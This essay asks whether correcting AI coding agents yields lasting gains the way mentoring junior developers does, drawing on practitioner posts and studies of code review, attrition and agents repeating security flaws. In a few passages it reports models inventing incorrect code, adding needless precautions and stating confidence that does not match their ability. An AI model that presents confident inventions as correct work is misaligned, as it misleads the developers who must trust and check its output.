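# Does supervising an AI coding tool pay off the way supervising a junior developer does?

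## Delegating code, and why AI tools are compared to junior developers

Delegating code means handing a programming task to someone else while remaining responsible for the result. In most software teams, experienced programmers delegate to junior developers, who are early in their careers or new to a codebase and need a colleague to explain the work and to review and correct their code. Since about 2023, many programmers have also delegated to AI tools built on language models, which they often compare to junior developers or interns. The comparison implies that programmers should supervise the tool as they would a junior developer, but how far that advice holds depends on what correcting the tool achieves.

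Suppose a senior developer would need an hour to write a function that exports a customer's orders to a spreadsheet. The senior instead spends fifteen minutes writing out what the function must do and hands the task over. The code that comes back looks right, since it runs, uses sensible names and passes its tests. The senior reads it and tries it out for twenty minutes before finding that, for any customer with more than a hundred orders, the export stops at the hundredth and gives no warning. Explaining the problem takes another fifteen minutes, and checking the second version takes another twenty. Delegating the task has taken seventy minutes of the senior's time, ten more than writing the function would have.

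The usual reason to keep supervising a junior developer is that the junior will soon write better code. People who use AI tools give a different reason, which is that they will soon know the tool better and will ask for the right thing and look for faults in the right place.

A simple formula shows where each improvement would have to appear. *The Futzing Fraction*, by the programmer Glyph (2025), adds the time to write an instruction, wait for the result and check it to the price of the tool. It then divides the total by the acceptance rate, P, which is the share of attempts good enough to use without another try. In the export example, leaving out waiting and price, one attempt takes thirty-five minutes of oversight effort, meaning the supervisor's time spent on instructing, checking and correcting. With P at one half, a usable result takes two attempts on average, or seventy minutes. If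 a junior improves until P is three quarters, the average falls to about forty-seven minutes. A user who has learned where a tool tends to fail might check in ten minutes instead of twenty, which brings the average to fifty minutes with P still at one half. Either way, delegation now takes less than the hour, and the saving is a learning return, meaning that someone does better next time because of a correction. These figures are invented and the formula is crude. Glyph notes that later attempts in the same conversation may have better odds than the first.

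Even an experienced developer can miss a fault in AI-written code. Simon Willison, who works with Python and the SQLite database every day, gives an example in *Notes from my appearance on the Software Misadventures Podcast* (2024). He reported a bug to GitHub, the code-hosting company, because Python on its Windows machines apparently could not load SQLite extensions. The bug was in his test, which he had asked Anthropic's model Claude to write. Claude had made up the wrong code for loading an extension, and Willison had to withdraw the report.

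### Reviewing a colleague and running an agent

Before a junior's change joins the shared code, it normally goes through code review, in which a colleague reads it and comments on it. The junior revises the change until the reviewer approves it. The obvious purpose of review is to catch bugs, but Glyph (2026), in *What Is Code Review For?*, thinks people are bad at that and gives more weight to what he calls acculturation, in which established team members use review to show newer ones the codebase's existing tools and habits. For example, a newcomer who writes a routine from scratch learns that one already exists, and next time looks for an existing one first.

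Answering a junior's questions works the same way. In Glyph's account, a junior, Bob, misunderstands part of the system and asks a staff engineer, Alice, about it. Her answer corrects his understanding, so his later questions are fewer and better informed. After enough of these exchanges, Bob answers other people's questions. Until then, he may take more from the team than he contributes. This stretch is usually called the ramp-up period, and it is why the programmer Kent Beck, quoted in Willison (2025), describes hiring a junior as a bet.

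A coding agent works differently. It consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, called the harness. The model only takes in text and produces text. The harness gives it a list of tools, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command, and a format for requesting them. As Willison's *How coding agents work* describes, when the model's output contains a request in that format, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. An agent with the export task would request the file that holds the order code, receive its contents, produce an edit, request a test run, receive an error message and produce another edit. The loop continues until the agent meets the goal or stops trying. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison considers running the code the most important step, because it lets the agent work towards software that demonstrably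 functions rather than text that only looks like it.

### What a correction changes inside the tool

A language model's output depends on two things, its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that turn the incoming text into a prediction of what comes next. The developer sets them through training, which means running the model on examples, measuring the error in its predictions, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. In a later stage, the model may instead attempt programming tasks whose results a computer can check, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, credits a year of such training at OpenAI and Anthropic for the jump in coding agents at the end of 2025. After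 a vendor releases a model, its weights stay the same however much people use it.

The context is the text that the model receives on a given run: the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request, the files the agent has opened, and the conversation so far. A model keeps nothing from one run to the next. A chat seems to have a memory because the software resends the entire conversation with every new message. In Willison's example, a user asks for a Python function that downloads a file, gets one that uses Python's built-in library, and replies that it should use the requests library instead. The model hasn't changed, but its context now includes the user's objection, so the next version uses requests.

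Saying that a tool does not learn from a correction means that the correction leaves the model's weights unchanged and affects the output only while its text, or a note about it, is in the context. If someone asks for the same function in a new session without that text, the model is as likely to use the built-in library as it was before the correction. A junior developer who has been told about the hundred-order limit once does not need to be reminded every day.

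This claim is narrower than it may sound, because users can save a correction and have the agent read it every session. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent, Claude Code, each session begins with a fresh context window, but two things carry knowledge across sessions: an instruction file, CLAUDE.md, which the user writes, and notes that the agent writes from the user's corrections and preferences. Both are loaded as context, which the model does not treat as enforced settings. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison writes that models do not learn from past mistakes, but coding agents can if someone deliberately updates their instructions and tools.

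In *The Robot is not a Junior Developer*, the developer Kristian Dupont compares changing a model's weights to a long course of study, after which the student takes certain assumptions for granted. Adding to the context is like letting the student bring notes into the exam. Dupont thinks the right page of notes can matter more than years of study for a narrow question, but someone has to choose that page.

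### From intern to junior developer

The comparison with a beginner is about as old as the wide use of chatbots. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, was calling AI an intern by May 2023, according to Business Insider's *A Wharton professor says AI is like an 'intern'* (2023). In One Useful Thing's *On-boarding your AI Intern*, he told readers to delegate dull and time-consuming tasks, to review the results because the AI often made things up, and to expect to need five to ten hours of use to get a feel for its strengths. He also wrote of training the intern, but the method he recommended was to point out a mistake and see whether the next answer improved or whether the request had lacked some information, which all happens within one conversation.

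Willison's version, from the 2024 podcast, was a "weird intern" who has memorised the documentation of every programming language, is wildly overconfident and sometimes comes up with absurd ideas. A developer can tell this intern to redo the work, or just to "do better", without feeling guilty. The image is a warning not to infer judgement from fluency and wide reading, which are some evidence of it in a person but very weak evidence in a language model.

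Later versions of the comparison include the AI's forgetting. In November 2024, Mollick (quoted in Willison, 2024) dropped the comparison to an intern because recent models were already better than most interns. He instead compared AI to an endlessly patient new coworker who forgets everything with each new conversation. A year later, the engineer Liz Fong-Jones (quoted in Willison, 2025) described a junior developer who has read every textbook in the world, has no practical experience of your codebase and tends to forget anything you said more than an hour ago. Because of this forgetting, she advises putting sticky notes on the junior's desk about where the style guide is, which interfaces to use and what remains to be done. She also advises clearing them out from time to time, because a hundred notes would confuse the junior. The notes stand for the AI's context, which the supervisor has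 to maintain.

Dan Shapiro turned the labels into a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) summarises its six steps, numbered zero to five, as follows.

| Level | Name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Takes completions in the editor or copies snippets from a chat |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over boilerplate and unimportant snippets, and reviews all of it |
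| 2 | Junior developer | Programs alongside the model and still reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full time while the AI writes most of it |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans like a manager, while agents do the work |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications and does not look at the code |

On this scale, "junior developer" describes a way of working, so the same model can sit at level 2 in one team and level 4 in another, depending on how much of the code people choose to read. Willison had seen level 5 in practice, in a demonstration by a very small team later identified as the AI team at the company StrongDM. Nobody on the team reviewed the code, and they spent their time designing tests and simulations to show that the software worked. He found the results convincing, though he was judging a few months of output.

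Most of these writers use the comparison to teach delegation. The supervisor has to state goals, divide up the work, and explain what a newcomer cannot guess. Willison (2026) quotes a post in which Mollick calls managing agents "really a management problem", and adds that much of people's management experience carries over. The comparison also gives a reason to review the work. In *An LLM is like a Well-Read, Skilled Junior*, Justin Skycak points out that a junior who lacks the background to a problem may solve the wrong one and honestly believe the job went well, so the junior's own report of success is weak evidence. All of this advice holds even if the tool never improves from being corrected. The comparison misleads when people expect ten minutes lost to supervision today to be recovered later, as they might be with a junior who learns.

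### How good the tools had become by late 2026

"Junior" no longer describes the skill of AI coding tools well. Before November 2025, Willison did not use Claude Code as his daily tool because he had to correct it too often for it to clearly save time. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and the default result was generally right. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) makes a much stronger claim about Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. In Willison's experience, the model can build any software that you can imagine and describe clearly. Others also date the change in AI coding tools to late 2025. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) quotes Adam Tornhill, a programmer of almost four decades, who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 and has directed agents since. These are practitioners' impressions, not measurements, and they come from people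 with the experience to describe software well and notice when it is wrong. Still, their accounts agree, and the tools they describe hardly resemble a struggling beginner.

Dupont therefore compares Claude to a talented senior developer, not a junior one, but a senior who is always on their first day with the team. Any senior who joins a project reads the code, infers its conventions and gets some of them wrong, because a common pattern may reflect a decision the team reversed last week. The real rules are in old commits, chat threads and half-remembered discussions. A person learns them over the following months, but the model starts every session with only the project history that someone has written down and given it.

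Dupont's account also changes the calculation for the export function. If nine attempts in ten are usable, delegating the job takes about thirty-nine minutes on average, compared with an hour to do it alone. Delegation therefore saves time from the first day, so future improvement isn't needed to justify it. But twenty of the thirty-five minutes in each attempt are spent checking, and correcting the tool does not by itself reduce the checking needed on later tasks.

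## The case that supervising juniors repays its cost

The usual argument for supervising juniors treats oversight effort as an investment. In its strongest form, it has four premises:

- At first, a junior's work costs the supervisor more time than it saves.
- Correcting the work changes the junior as well as the code.
- The change lasts, and it carries over to tasks that the supervisor has never corrected.
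- The team that spends time on the corrections keeps enough of the benefit to make up for it.

If all of this is true, a supervisor can lose time on nearly every task for months and still save time overall. In the export example, delegating took the senior ten minutes longer than doing the work alone, but it saved about thirteen minutes once three quarters of the junior's attempts were usable. If the junior's first forty tasks each lose ten minutes, the senior is 400 minutes behind. The next thirty tasks make up that loss, and every task after that is a gain. The investment fails if the junior keeps making the same mistakes, learns only how to export orders, or leaves after the fiftieth task.

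### What changes as a junior learns

The most obvious result of a junior's learning is fewer errors, but it saves the supervisor time in other ways too. Over a year or two, the junior who wrote the export function might change as follows.

| What changes | Early on | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | The export stops at the hundredth order | The junior tries the export on a customer with a thousand orders before handing it over |
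| Instructions | The senior spends fifteen minutes writing out what the function must do | The senior asks for "the same as the invoice export, but for orders" |
| Checking | The senior reads every line and runs the code | The senior reads the parts that could do damage |
| Tasks | One function | A whole feature, including the choice of how to build it |
| Asking for help | The junior guesses, or asks what the documentation already explains | The junior asks before making a choice that would be hard to reverse |
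| Supervision | The junior needs a reviewer | The junior reviews a newer colleague's code |

Delegating harder tasks saves the senior more time, because a feature that would take them a week to write doesn't take forty times as long to explain as a function that would take an hour. Checking is also faster when the junior has good judgement about when to ask, because they can tell the reviewer which parts are doubtful.

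How widely a lesson applies depends on what the junior takes from it. After the export bug, the junior might learn only that the company's order system returns a hundred records at a time, which helps the next time someone needs orders. The junior might also learn that many systems return long lists in parts, so a test should use a list long enough to be split. That lesson helps even in code the senior will never see. If the senior had quietly fixed the line without explaining the problem, the junior might have learned neither.

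### The valley of regret

In *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*, Beck calls the ramp-up period the "valley of regret". During this period, the company is paying a salary and using up senior developers' attention. In any month, the junior may get a better offer or decide that engineering is the wrong career, or the company may lay the junior off or run out of money. A longer ramp-up therefore costs more and gives the junior more time to leave before the team has recovered any of its investment.

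Beck assumes that a fifth of juniors leave each year, which he considers low for the technology industry. The share still there after *t* years is then 0.8 to the power *t*, so 36% leave before the end of a 24-month ramp-up period. Beck estimates that juniors who use AI tools to learn faster ramp up in nine months, by which time about 15% have left.

Charity Majors, an engineer, is more optimistic about juniors in general. In *Generative AI is not going to build your engineering team for you* (2024), she estimates that a junior becomes a net benefit after six months to a year, about as long as a newly hired senior takes. At Beck's rate of attrition, between 11% and 20% of juniors would leave within that time. Neither writer measured the ramp-up period, which presumably varies with the codebase and how well the team teaches.

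The share of juniors who leave early does not settle whether hiring them pays off, because those who stay may be productive for years. If juniors always leave at the same rate, which extends Beck's assumption, the average hire spends about 1.6 years in a 24-month ramp-up period and about 2.9 years beyond it, counting early leavers as zero years beyond it. The company breaks even if its average monthly gain after ramp-up is at least 56% of its average monthly loss during ramp-up. With a nine-month ramp-up period, 18% is enough. Real attrition is less regular, but the calculation shows that hiring juniors can still be worthwhile when a third of them leave before they pay off.

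Majors also disputes the premise that juniors are a net drain. She thinks it is a huge mistake to assume this of anyone below senior level, and says that some of the most productive engineers she has known were at the intermediate level, with few meetings and little mentoring to do. If she is right, supervising juniors is easier to justify, because there is less loss to recover. The premise is a concession to people who doubt the value of juniors, and the rest of the argument is meant to show that the investment can pay off even if the premise is true.

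Beck adds that developers who have ramped up go on to mentor others, so shortening one person's ramp-up also lets everyone they later help progress sooner. In Majors's experience, the best mentor for a junior is usually someone just one level ahead, who still remembers what was confusing. A team that has trained one junior can therefore hand part of the next one's supervision to someone whose time costs less than a senior's.

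### Code review as teaching

Much of the correction that juniors get comes through code review. For an early study of what developers want from review, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers at Microsoft, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Their interview guide had no questions about learning, but all but one interviewee brought it up. Some read other people's reviews in order to learn, and reviewers said that they learned from the code they reviewed, just as developers learned from reviews of their code.

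In the survey, 38% of the programmers listed knowledge transfer among their top three reasons for code review, while 78% listed finding defects. Several managers wrote that review educates junior developers, though no manager gave knowledge transfer as the main reason.

The comments contained less explicit teaching than these answers suggest. Of the 570, only 12 were specifically about passing on knowledge, while 78 concerned defects and 165 suggested improvements such as clearer or simpler code. The count of 12 surely understates the teaching, because Bacchelli and Bird used that category for comments that sent the author to documentation or another outside resource. A comment that points out unnecessary code can also teach the author something. Still, the study mostly shows that developers believe review teaches people, since Bacchelli and Bird did not track whether anyone's code got better.

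*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) analysed the logs of about nine million code changes at Google. Developers who had joined within the past year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as those who had been there longer. The paper suggests that reviewers have fewer questions once a developer knows the codebase, and that the educational side of review "may pay off over time". The pattern would appear if juniors learn and then need less checking, but also if reviewers went easier on established colleagues or if the developers who drew the most criticism tended to leave.

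Caulo, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Transfer in Modern Code Review*, tested more directly whether review improves developers' work. They followed 728 developers on open-source GitHub projects over about four years. They reasoned that if review teaches, developers who had been through more reviews would submit better changes, so projects would accept more of their work, approve it sooner, ask for fewer corrections and discuss it in a friendlier tone. They found no clear benefit from past reviews on most of these measures. Acceptance did rise slightly with the number of changes a developer had written, reviewed or not, so practice may matter more than review.

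Caulo and colleagues were surprised by the result and remained convinced that review passes on knowledge. They reasonably suspected that their measures were at fault. Experienced developers tend to submit more complex changes, and a harder change may take as long to approve as an easy one did years earlier. A junior who moves from single functions to whole features could therefore appear to have learned nothing. The study is weak evidence that developers don't learn from review, but it shows that the benefit is hard to detect by counting accepted changes.

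In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, Edward Yang explains why a reviewer would still want to address comments to a person when a tool wrote the code. Yang reviews changes to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and many of them now come from people working with language models. These models often add needless precautions, such as a check for a kind of value that can never occur in that part of the system. If Yang only wanted the code fixed, he could give his comments straight to the coding agent. He writes them to the developer because the developer either didn't read the code or didn't see anything wrong with it. Once the two agree about what is always true in the system, which is the kind of agreement between colleagues that Yang calls "human alignment", the developer can have such faults removed before Yang sees the change.

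On this account, a review comment succeeds when the reviewer never has to repeat it. Ideally, Yang would work the way he does with long-standing senior teammates, trusting their small decisions while he thinks about the larger design. He also expects to have much less patience with people he has to keep telling the same things.

Some juniors who stay will never become productive, but Beck's arithmetic assumes that they all eventually do. If one in ten of those who stay for 24 months never does, the share of hires who pay off falls from 64% to about 58%. That drop is modest, but a junior who stays without improving can cost more than one who leaves, because the supervision continues. The supervisor can notice the problem because the same correction keeps coming up. The learning argument therefore justifies patience with new mistakes much more than with repeated ones, and a team that never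 checks whether its corrections work cannot rely on that argument.

### What happened when engineers sat near their teammates

The best evidence that feedback has lasting effects comes from *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, a study by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais of where software engineers sat. The engineers worked at an online retailer, one of the 500 largest US companies, and the study covered 2019 to 2024. They were 29 years old on average and had been at the company for only 1.4 years, so many of them were still learning the job. Colleagues had to review every change to business-critical code, and in 70% of reviews the reviewer had been at the company longer than the author. Managers asked senior staff to explain the reasons for their suggestions so that the author would learn.

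Before the pandemic, the company's headquarters had two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. Some teams sat together in one building and others were split between the two, often because no desk was free near the team when someone joined. Split teams tended to hold their short daily meetings by video. In 2020 the offices closed and everyone worked from home, which took away the advantage of sitting together. In 2022 and 2023 the company told people to come back, first for two days a week and then for three. By then the headquarters was a single building, and the return reunited some teams while others still had members in distant offices or at home.

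The two kinds of team might differ in other ways, so comparing them directly would not show the effect of sitting together. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much each group changed when the offices closed. This removes any constant difference between the groups, along with anything that affected both equally, such as the general disruption of the pandemic.

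While the offices were open, engineers on teams that sat together received 1.92 more comments on each change than engineers on split teams, after adjustment for factors such as the length of the change and the engineer's age and time at the company. Once everyone was at home, the gap shrank by 1.35 comments to 0.57. When the researchers also compared each engineer with his or her own earlier record, the gap shrank by 1.47 comments, or 18.3% of the roughly eight comments per change that engineers on the teams sitting together had been receiving. That 18.3% is the study's main estimate of how much being near teammates increases feedback.

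The whole drop in comments came from teammates, the people whose distance had changed. If the drop had occurred because the teams sitting together had work that needed more discussion before the pandemic than afterwards, comments from people outside the team should have fallen too, but they did not.

The lost comments were also useful. Emanuel and colleagues hired outside software engineers to rate more than 5,000 comments, then trained a program on those ratings to estimate the quality of the rest. Comments that the program classed as helpful, well explained or likely to change the code fell by 21% to 23%, more than comments overall. A decline in follow-up discussion made up about half of the total drop. When engineers sat near their teammates, they asked more questions about the comments they received and got more explanation. Working in buildings a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback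 as much as working in different states.

Engineers with the most to learn lost the most feedback when they could no longer sit with their team. Those under 29 received 2.47 fewer comments per change, while the researchers detected no clear loss for older engineers. People with less than sixteen months at the company received 2.03 fewer comments, and the others received 1.13 fewer. The researchers detected no effect on engineers who were neither young nor new. Women lost 3.71 comments and men lost 1.01, partly because women asked fewer colleagues for feedback when they could not ask in person.

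More feedback would be worth little if the code stayed the same. The researchers had two rough measures of code quality, both available only from the end of 2020. Disposable code, meaning new files deleted within six months, appeared in 15% of changes. Serious bugs, which they identified from changes that were immediately and completely undone, appeared in 3.5%.

After the company asked employees to work in the office three days a week, engineers whose whole team was based there became 2.2 percentage points less likely to add disposable code and 1.4 points less likely to introduce a serious bug, compared with engineers on scattered teams. For new hires, the drop in the likelihood of introducing a serious bug was 2.7 points. The earlier two-day policy had no such effect, but people came in only 0.6 days a week on average under it.

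Those improvements might come from teammates catching faults in review before they reached the shared code, rather than from learning. If the engineers had learned, their code should have stayed better after the extra feedback stopped, which could be tested once everyone was working from home. Everyone then received similar amounts of feedback, but engineers who had sat with their teams before the closures were 3.09 points less likely to introduce a serious bug and 2.37 points less likely to write disposable code. The longer they had sat with their teams, the better their code was. Much of the difference remained between engineers now on the same team.

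This is the study's most important result for the learning argument, but it rests on a weaker design than the result about comments. The researchers had no measure of anyone's code from before the closures, so they could not compare each engineer with an earlier record. They adjusted for age, time at the company and type of work, but engineers on the teams that sat together may have been better from the start. The link with the length of time spent together makes that less likely. The result is also some evidence against the suspicion, raised by the GitHub study, that engineers improve through practice alone, because it compares people of similar age and time at the company who had received different amounts of feedback.

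Teaching reduced engineers' output, and senior engineers lost the most. Before the offices closed, senior engineers who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer changes a month for the main codebase than those on split teams, a large gap given that a typical engineer wrote about two. When everyone went home, the seniors who had sat with their teams gained 0.58 changes a month relative to those on split teams. The loss returned under the three-day policy, when engineers aged 29 or over whose teams were back together wrote 1.4 fewer changes a month across all the company's code. Younger engineers showed no detectable loss. When the researchers presented their findings at the company, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

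It is harder to say whether the retailer came out ahead. After the closures, junior engineers who had sat with their teams gained 0.30 changes a month relative to other juniors, which Emanuel and colleagues attribute partly to what they had learned. That is about half of what the seniors gained from no longer having the juniors beside them. If we counted only the number of changes, teaching would look like a loss in a year like 2020. The case for it depends on the better code and on how many more years the juniors keep writing it, and Emanuel and colleagues don't put a single value on these. Engineers on split teams also had their code reviewed, so the study compares more feedback with somewhat less. The first hours of supervising a beginner may well be worth more than the additional comments measured here.

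### Who keeps the benefit

A company can pay for all this teaching and then lose the junior to a competitor. The economist Gary Becker analysed this problem in 1964 by distinguishing general training, which makes a worker more productive at any employer, from firm-specific training, which is useful only at the current one. In the export example, the habit of testing with long lists is general, while knowing that the company's order system returns a hundred records at a time is firm-specific.

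The two kinds of training differ in who has reason to pay for them. Other employers will pay more for a developer with better general skills, so the company that taught those skills must raise the developer's salary or risk losing the developer. Either way, the worker gets most of the benefit. In Becker's theory, the worker therefore bears the cost, usually by accepting lower pay while learning. Firm-specific knowledge is worth nothing to other employers, so the company can keep some of the gain and is willing to pay for some of the training. It also has reason to share the gain with the worker, because someone who earns more by staying is less likely to leave, and the company loses its investment when a worker leaves.

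The retailer's records fit this theory fairly well. While the offices were closed, 1.2% of the engineers who had sat with their teams left each month for what they said was a better job, compared with 0.9% of similar engineers from split teams. By the end of the closures, almost a quarter of the first group and a sixth of the second had left for such jobs. The difference was mostly among younger engineers, who had probably received more general advice about writing code. It was no greater among people new to the company, who were more likely to be learning about the company's own tools.

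The company does not seem to have paid people more for what they had learned. The paper's 2023 version reported that sitting near teammates held back pay rises at first and increased them later. The 2026 version instead reports similar total pay for engineers from both kinds of team, before and after the closures. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that the company rewarded people for doing well relative to their own teammates, so an engineer whose whole team had improved received little extra reward. Other companies could then offer more pay.

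Majors lists loyalty among the reasons to hire juniors and says they often stay for years with a company that invests in them. The retailer's experience is a reason to doubt that good training is enough to keep people, though an engineer working from home may also feel less attached to a team than one who sees it every day. Still, the extra departures came to about three percentage points a year. If Beck's attrition rate were 23% instead of 20%, the share lost during a 24-month ramp-up would rise from 36% to 41%. Hiring juniors would be a worse investment but still a worthwhile one, and the company could keep more of the people it has trained by paying them closer to what other employers would.

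Even when training a junior pays off for the company, it may not pay off for the manager who has to approve it. A manager judged on quarterly results would see the cost of a 24-month ramp-up in all eight quarters, and might change jobs before the return arrived. Engineering managers often tell Beck that they would love to hire juniors but can't spare the ramp-up time at the moment. He advises managing juniors for learning rather than production. For example, a junior who finishes a task early should spend the extra time asking how else they could have done it and whether the code could be simpler, rather than building another feature. This is sensible if the aim is to shorten the ramp-up, but it requires the manager to give up visible output now.

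The senior who does the teaching has a similar problem. The retailer expected reviewers to give feedback when asked but didn't reward detailed comments, because people could too easily have earned the reward with superficial ones. A senior who wrote fewer changes because of a junior's questions could easily look less productive. Majors does see one immediate benefit for the senior, who thinks a problem through more carefully when explaining a correction. Otherwise, a junior's learning can make supervision worthwhile for a team or company but gives an individual reviewer much less reason to spend an extra quarter of an hour on it.

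A company can also avoid training juniors by hiring engineers whom others have trained. While the retailer's offices were closed, less than a third of its new engineers were under 29, compared with more than half before the closures and after the return. Emanuel and colleagues see this as hiring talent that had become harder to develop in-house. This can work for one company, but only as long as enough others keep training juniors. Majors finds that nearly everyone thinks hiring juniors is good but that someone else should do it. By her estimate, it takes at least seven years to produce a competent senior engineer, so if the industry stopped training juniors, companies might not notice the shortage until it was too late to fix quickly.

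## The case that correcting a tool earns no such return

Critics of the junior comparison can accept the whole argument for training people and still object that it applies only to someone who learns. The first of its four premises may well be true of a coding tool, whose work can also take more time than it saves. For such a tool, critics reject the second and third premises, that a correction has a lasting effect and that it improves work on other tasks, because correcting the code leaves the model unchanged.

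In *Agents Aren't Juniors, They Are Amnesiac Spies*, the programmer Avdi Grimm describes telling a coding agent called Augment to use the Table Data Gateway pattern, which keeps all the code that reads and writes a database table in one place. The agent did so perfectly the first time, and Grimm thinks a junior would have needed far more help. But he says the agent's next attempt will be no better, however often he reorganises its code or tells it how to do so. He compares it to a film spy with amnesia, who discovers remarkable skills when a situation calls for them but forms only superficial new memories.

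Many developers would like a tool that does learn. A participant in *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), a study of how developers want AI agents to behave, had reviewed 1,500 code changes and wanted an agent to learn from the review comments and apply them to new changes. The study gives the same reason for wanting this from an agent as from a junior developer: the senior doesn't have to explain the context, give the feedback or fix the bug a second time. Aggarwal (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, argues that agents repeat mistakes because they have no way to retain reviewers' feedback, and tries to provide one with an instruction file.

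### Patience and trust

The fullest criticism of the word "junior" comes from Kretz and Steinhagen (2026), in *Your AI Coding Assistant Is Not a “Junior Developer”*. Both are senior scientists who write detector and accelerator software at a particle-accelerator centre in Darmstadt. They argue that the word carries over habits that experienced people rightly have towards new colleagues, who get the benefit of the doubt, time spent on mentoring, and some trust in advance because they are expected to earn it by visibly growing. They think a language model cannot earn that patience or trust, and they list five differences between a model and a junior developer.

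| | Junior colleague | AI coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Learns from each task and develops judgement over months | Keeps no learning between sessions and improves only through retraining |
| Understanding | Builds a causal model of the subject through practice and feedback | Produces output from statistical associations in its training data |
| Errors | Tend to come from inexperience, and others can trace them | Include fluent, confident inventions that are hard to predict |
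| Accountability | Answers to colleagues, institutions and professional norms | Has none, so the person using it answers for the work |
| Uncertainty | Says when a task is too hard and asks for help | Expresses confidence that does not reliably match its ability |

The row about learning matters most for whether oversight is worth the effort. The row about understanding is the easiest to dispute, especially now that tools can build whole programs from a clear description, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Even if an assistant understood databases perfectly, someone would still have to remind it of the hundred-order limit in the next session, unless the limit was written down somewhere the assistant would read.

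Patience and trust also need different justifications. A patient supervisor accepts a loss now for a gain later, which makes sense only if the gain will come. Checking someone's work less because you trust them makes sense if the work is reliable, even if it isn't improving. Programmers rarely inspect the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, though nobody expects a compiler to learn from its users. Kretz and Steinhagen's comparison is therefore a stronger argument against patience with a tool than against ever trusting one. Trust would have to be based on the tool's record on similar work, and their rows on errors and uncertainty suggest that such a record may be a poor guide.

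They add that a supervisor can ask a junior what they were trying to do and will usually get an honest answer, whereas people can only infer a model's objectives from its behaviour. This affects how much a correction can achieve, whether or not it lasts. If the junior who wrote the export function says they thought the order system returned everything at once, the senior can correct that belief as well as the line of code.

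Kretz and Steinhagen use AI coding tools and recommend them for jobs such as reorganising code, writing routine sections and translating from one programming style to another. They also accept that the work of both junior developers and language models varies in quality, benefits from review and improves in a team with good engineering habits. But they object to treating this partial analogy as a full description of the relationship.

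### The same fault in a new session

Most of these writers argue from how language models work or from their own experience. Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) tested the claim directly in *PRECEPT* by correcting coding agents and checking whether the agents repeated the same kind of mistake.

The researchers used short Python tasks with one set of tests for whether the code worked and another for whether it was secure. Each of the 14 task sequences started with a task on which three agents (Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code) had all written working code with a security flaw. The researchers showed each agent the security tests its code had failed, without naming the flaw, and asked for a fix. The agents fixed the flaw 85.7% of the time, so they were usually able to write the secure version.

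Each agent whose fix passed was then given two more tasks prone to the same type of flaw, as defined by a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. One was a variant of the problem it had just fixed, and the other was a different problem. In some runs, the agent first worked on three or six unrelated tasks. When the later tasks came in a new session, the agents produced the flaw in 26.7% of attempts. Agents that had never received the correction did so in 27.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

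The researchers also gave the agent the later tasks in the same session as the correction, while the correction was still in its context. With no unrelated tasks in between, the flaw appeared in the following shares of attempts.

| Situation | Variant of the corrected problem | Different problem, same type of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier correction | 36.7% | 18.3% |
| New session after the correction | 35.6% | 21.7% |
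| Same session as the correction | 13.9% | 20.0% |

Keeping the correction in context cut the flaw by more than half on a variant of the same problem. It had no measurable effect on a different problem, though the agent could still read the whole exchange. A junior who learned this way from the export bug would remember the hundred-order limit all afternoon but still write an invoice export that stopped at the hundredth invoice. The third premise of the learning argument therefore fails here, because the agent lost the lesson by the next session and until then applied it only to close variants of the original task.

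The failure to generalise within a session may be partly a weakness of one model. All three agents ran on Qwen3.6, so Guo and colleagues compared three harnesses rather than three models, and a stronger model might generalise better from the same exchange. They also chose tasks that the agents failed especially often, so the percentages don't show how often agents write insecure code in ordinary work. The result for new sessions should apply much more widely, because no model with fixed weights can use a correction that is missing from its context. The agents' memory features were switched on, but no agent recorded a fix without being asked.

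A tool can still improve for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's corrections. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) used a newer model to rerun five tasks on which agents had failed in his own project, with and without the fix he had since added. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the old failure did not occur even without the fix. The user of such a tool gets better work after an upgrade, but would have got it without spending time on corrections.

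### Why the reviewer cannot relax

As a junior learns, the supervisor also learns what no longer needs checking. In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph describes how reviewers use what they know about a colleague to decide where to look. They might look for gaps in the tests when the colleague is early in their career, or for habits left over from an older language when the colleague has programmed for decades. Once reviewers have seen that a colleague has learned to avoid some type of problem, they can gradually stop looking for it.

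Glyph thinks neither shortcut works with a language model. Its mistakes are a more even mix of beginner and expert mistakes, and even very sophisticated models make common mistakes because the code they were trained on contains many of them. After correcting a mistake, the reviewer still has to look for it next time. Glyph concludes that giving a model feedback is unhelpful and that the reviewer should instead add an automatic test whenever the model makes an error.

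He also says that asking a model to write the code again means reviewing all of it again. This is true of a chatbot that rewrites the whole function after each complaint. A coding agent can edit just the faulty lines, and the reviewer can ask to see only those, although it is still worth checking that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The larger burden comes with the next task, when the reviewer has to read new code with the same suspicion as before.

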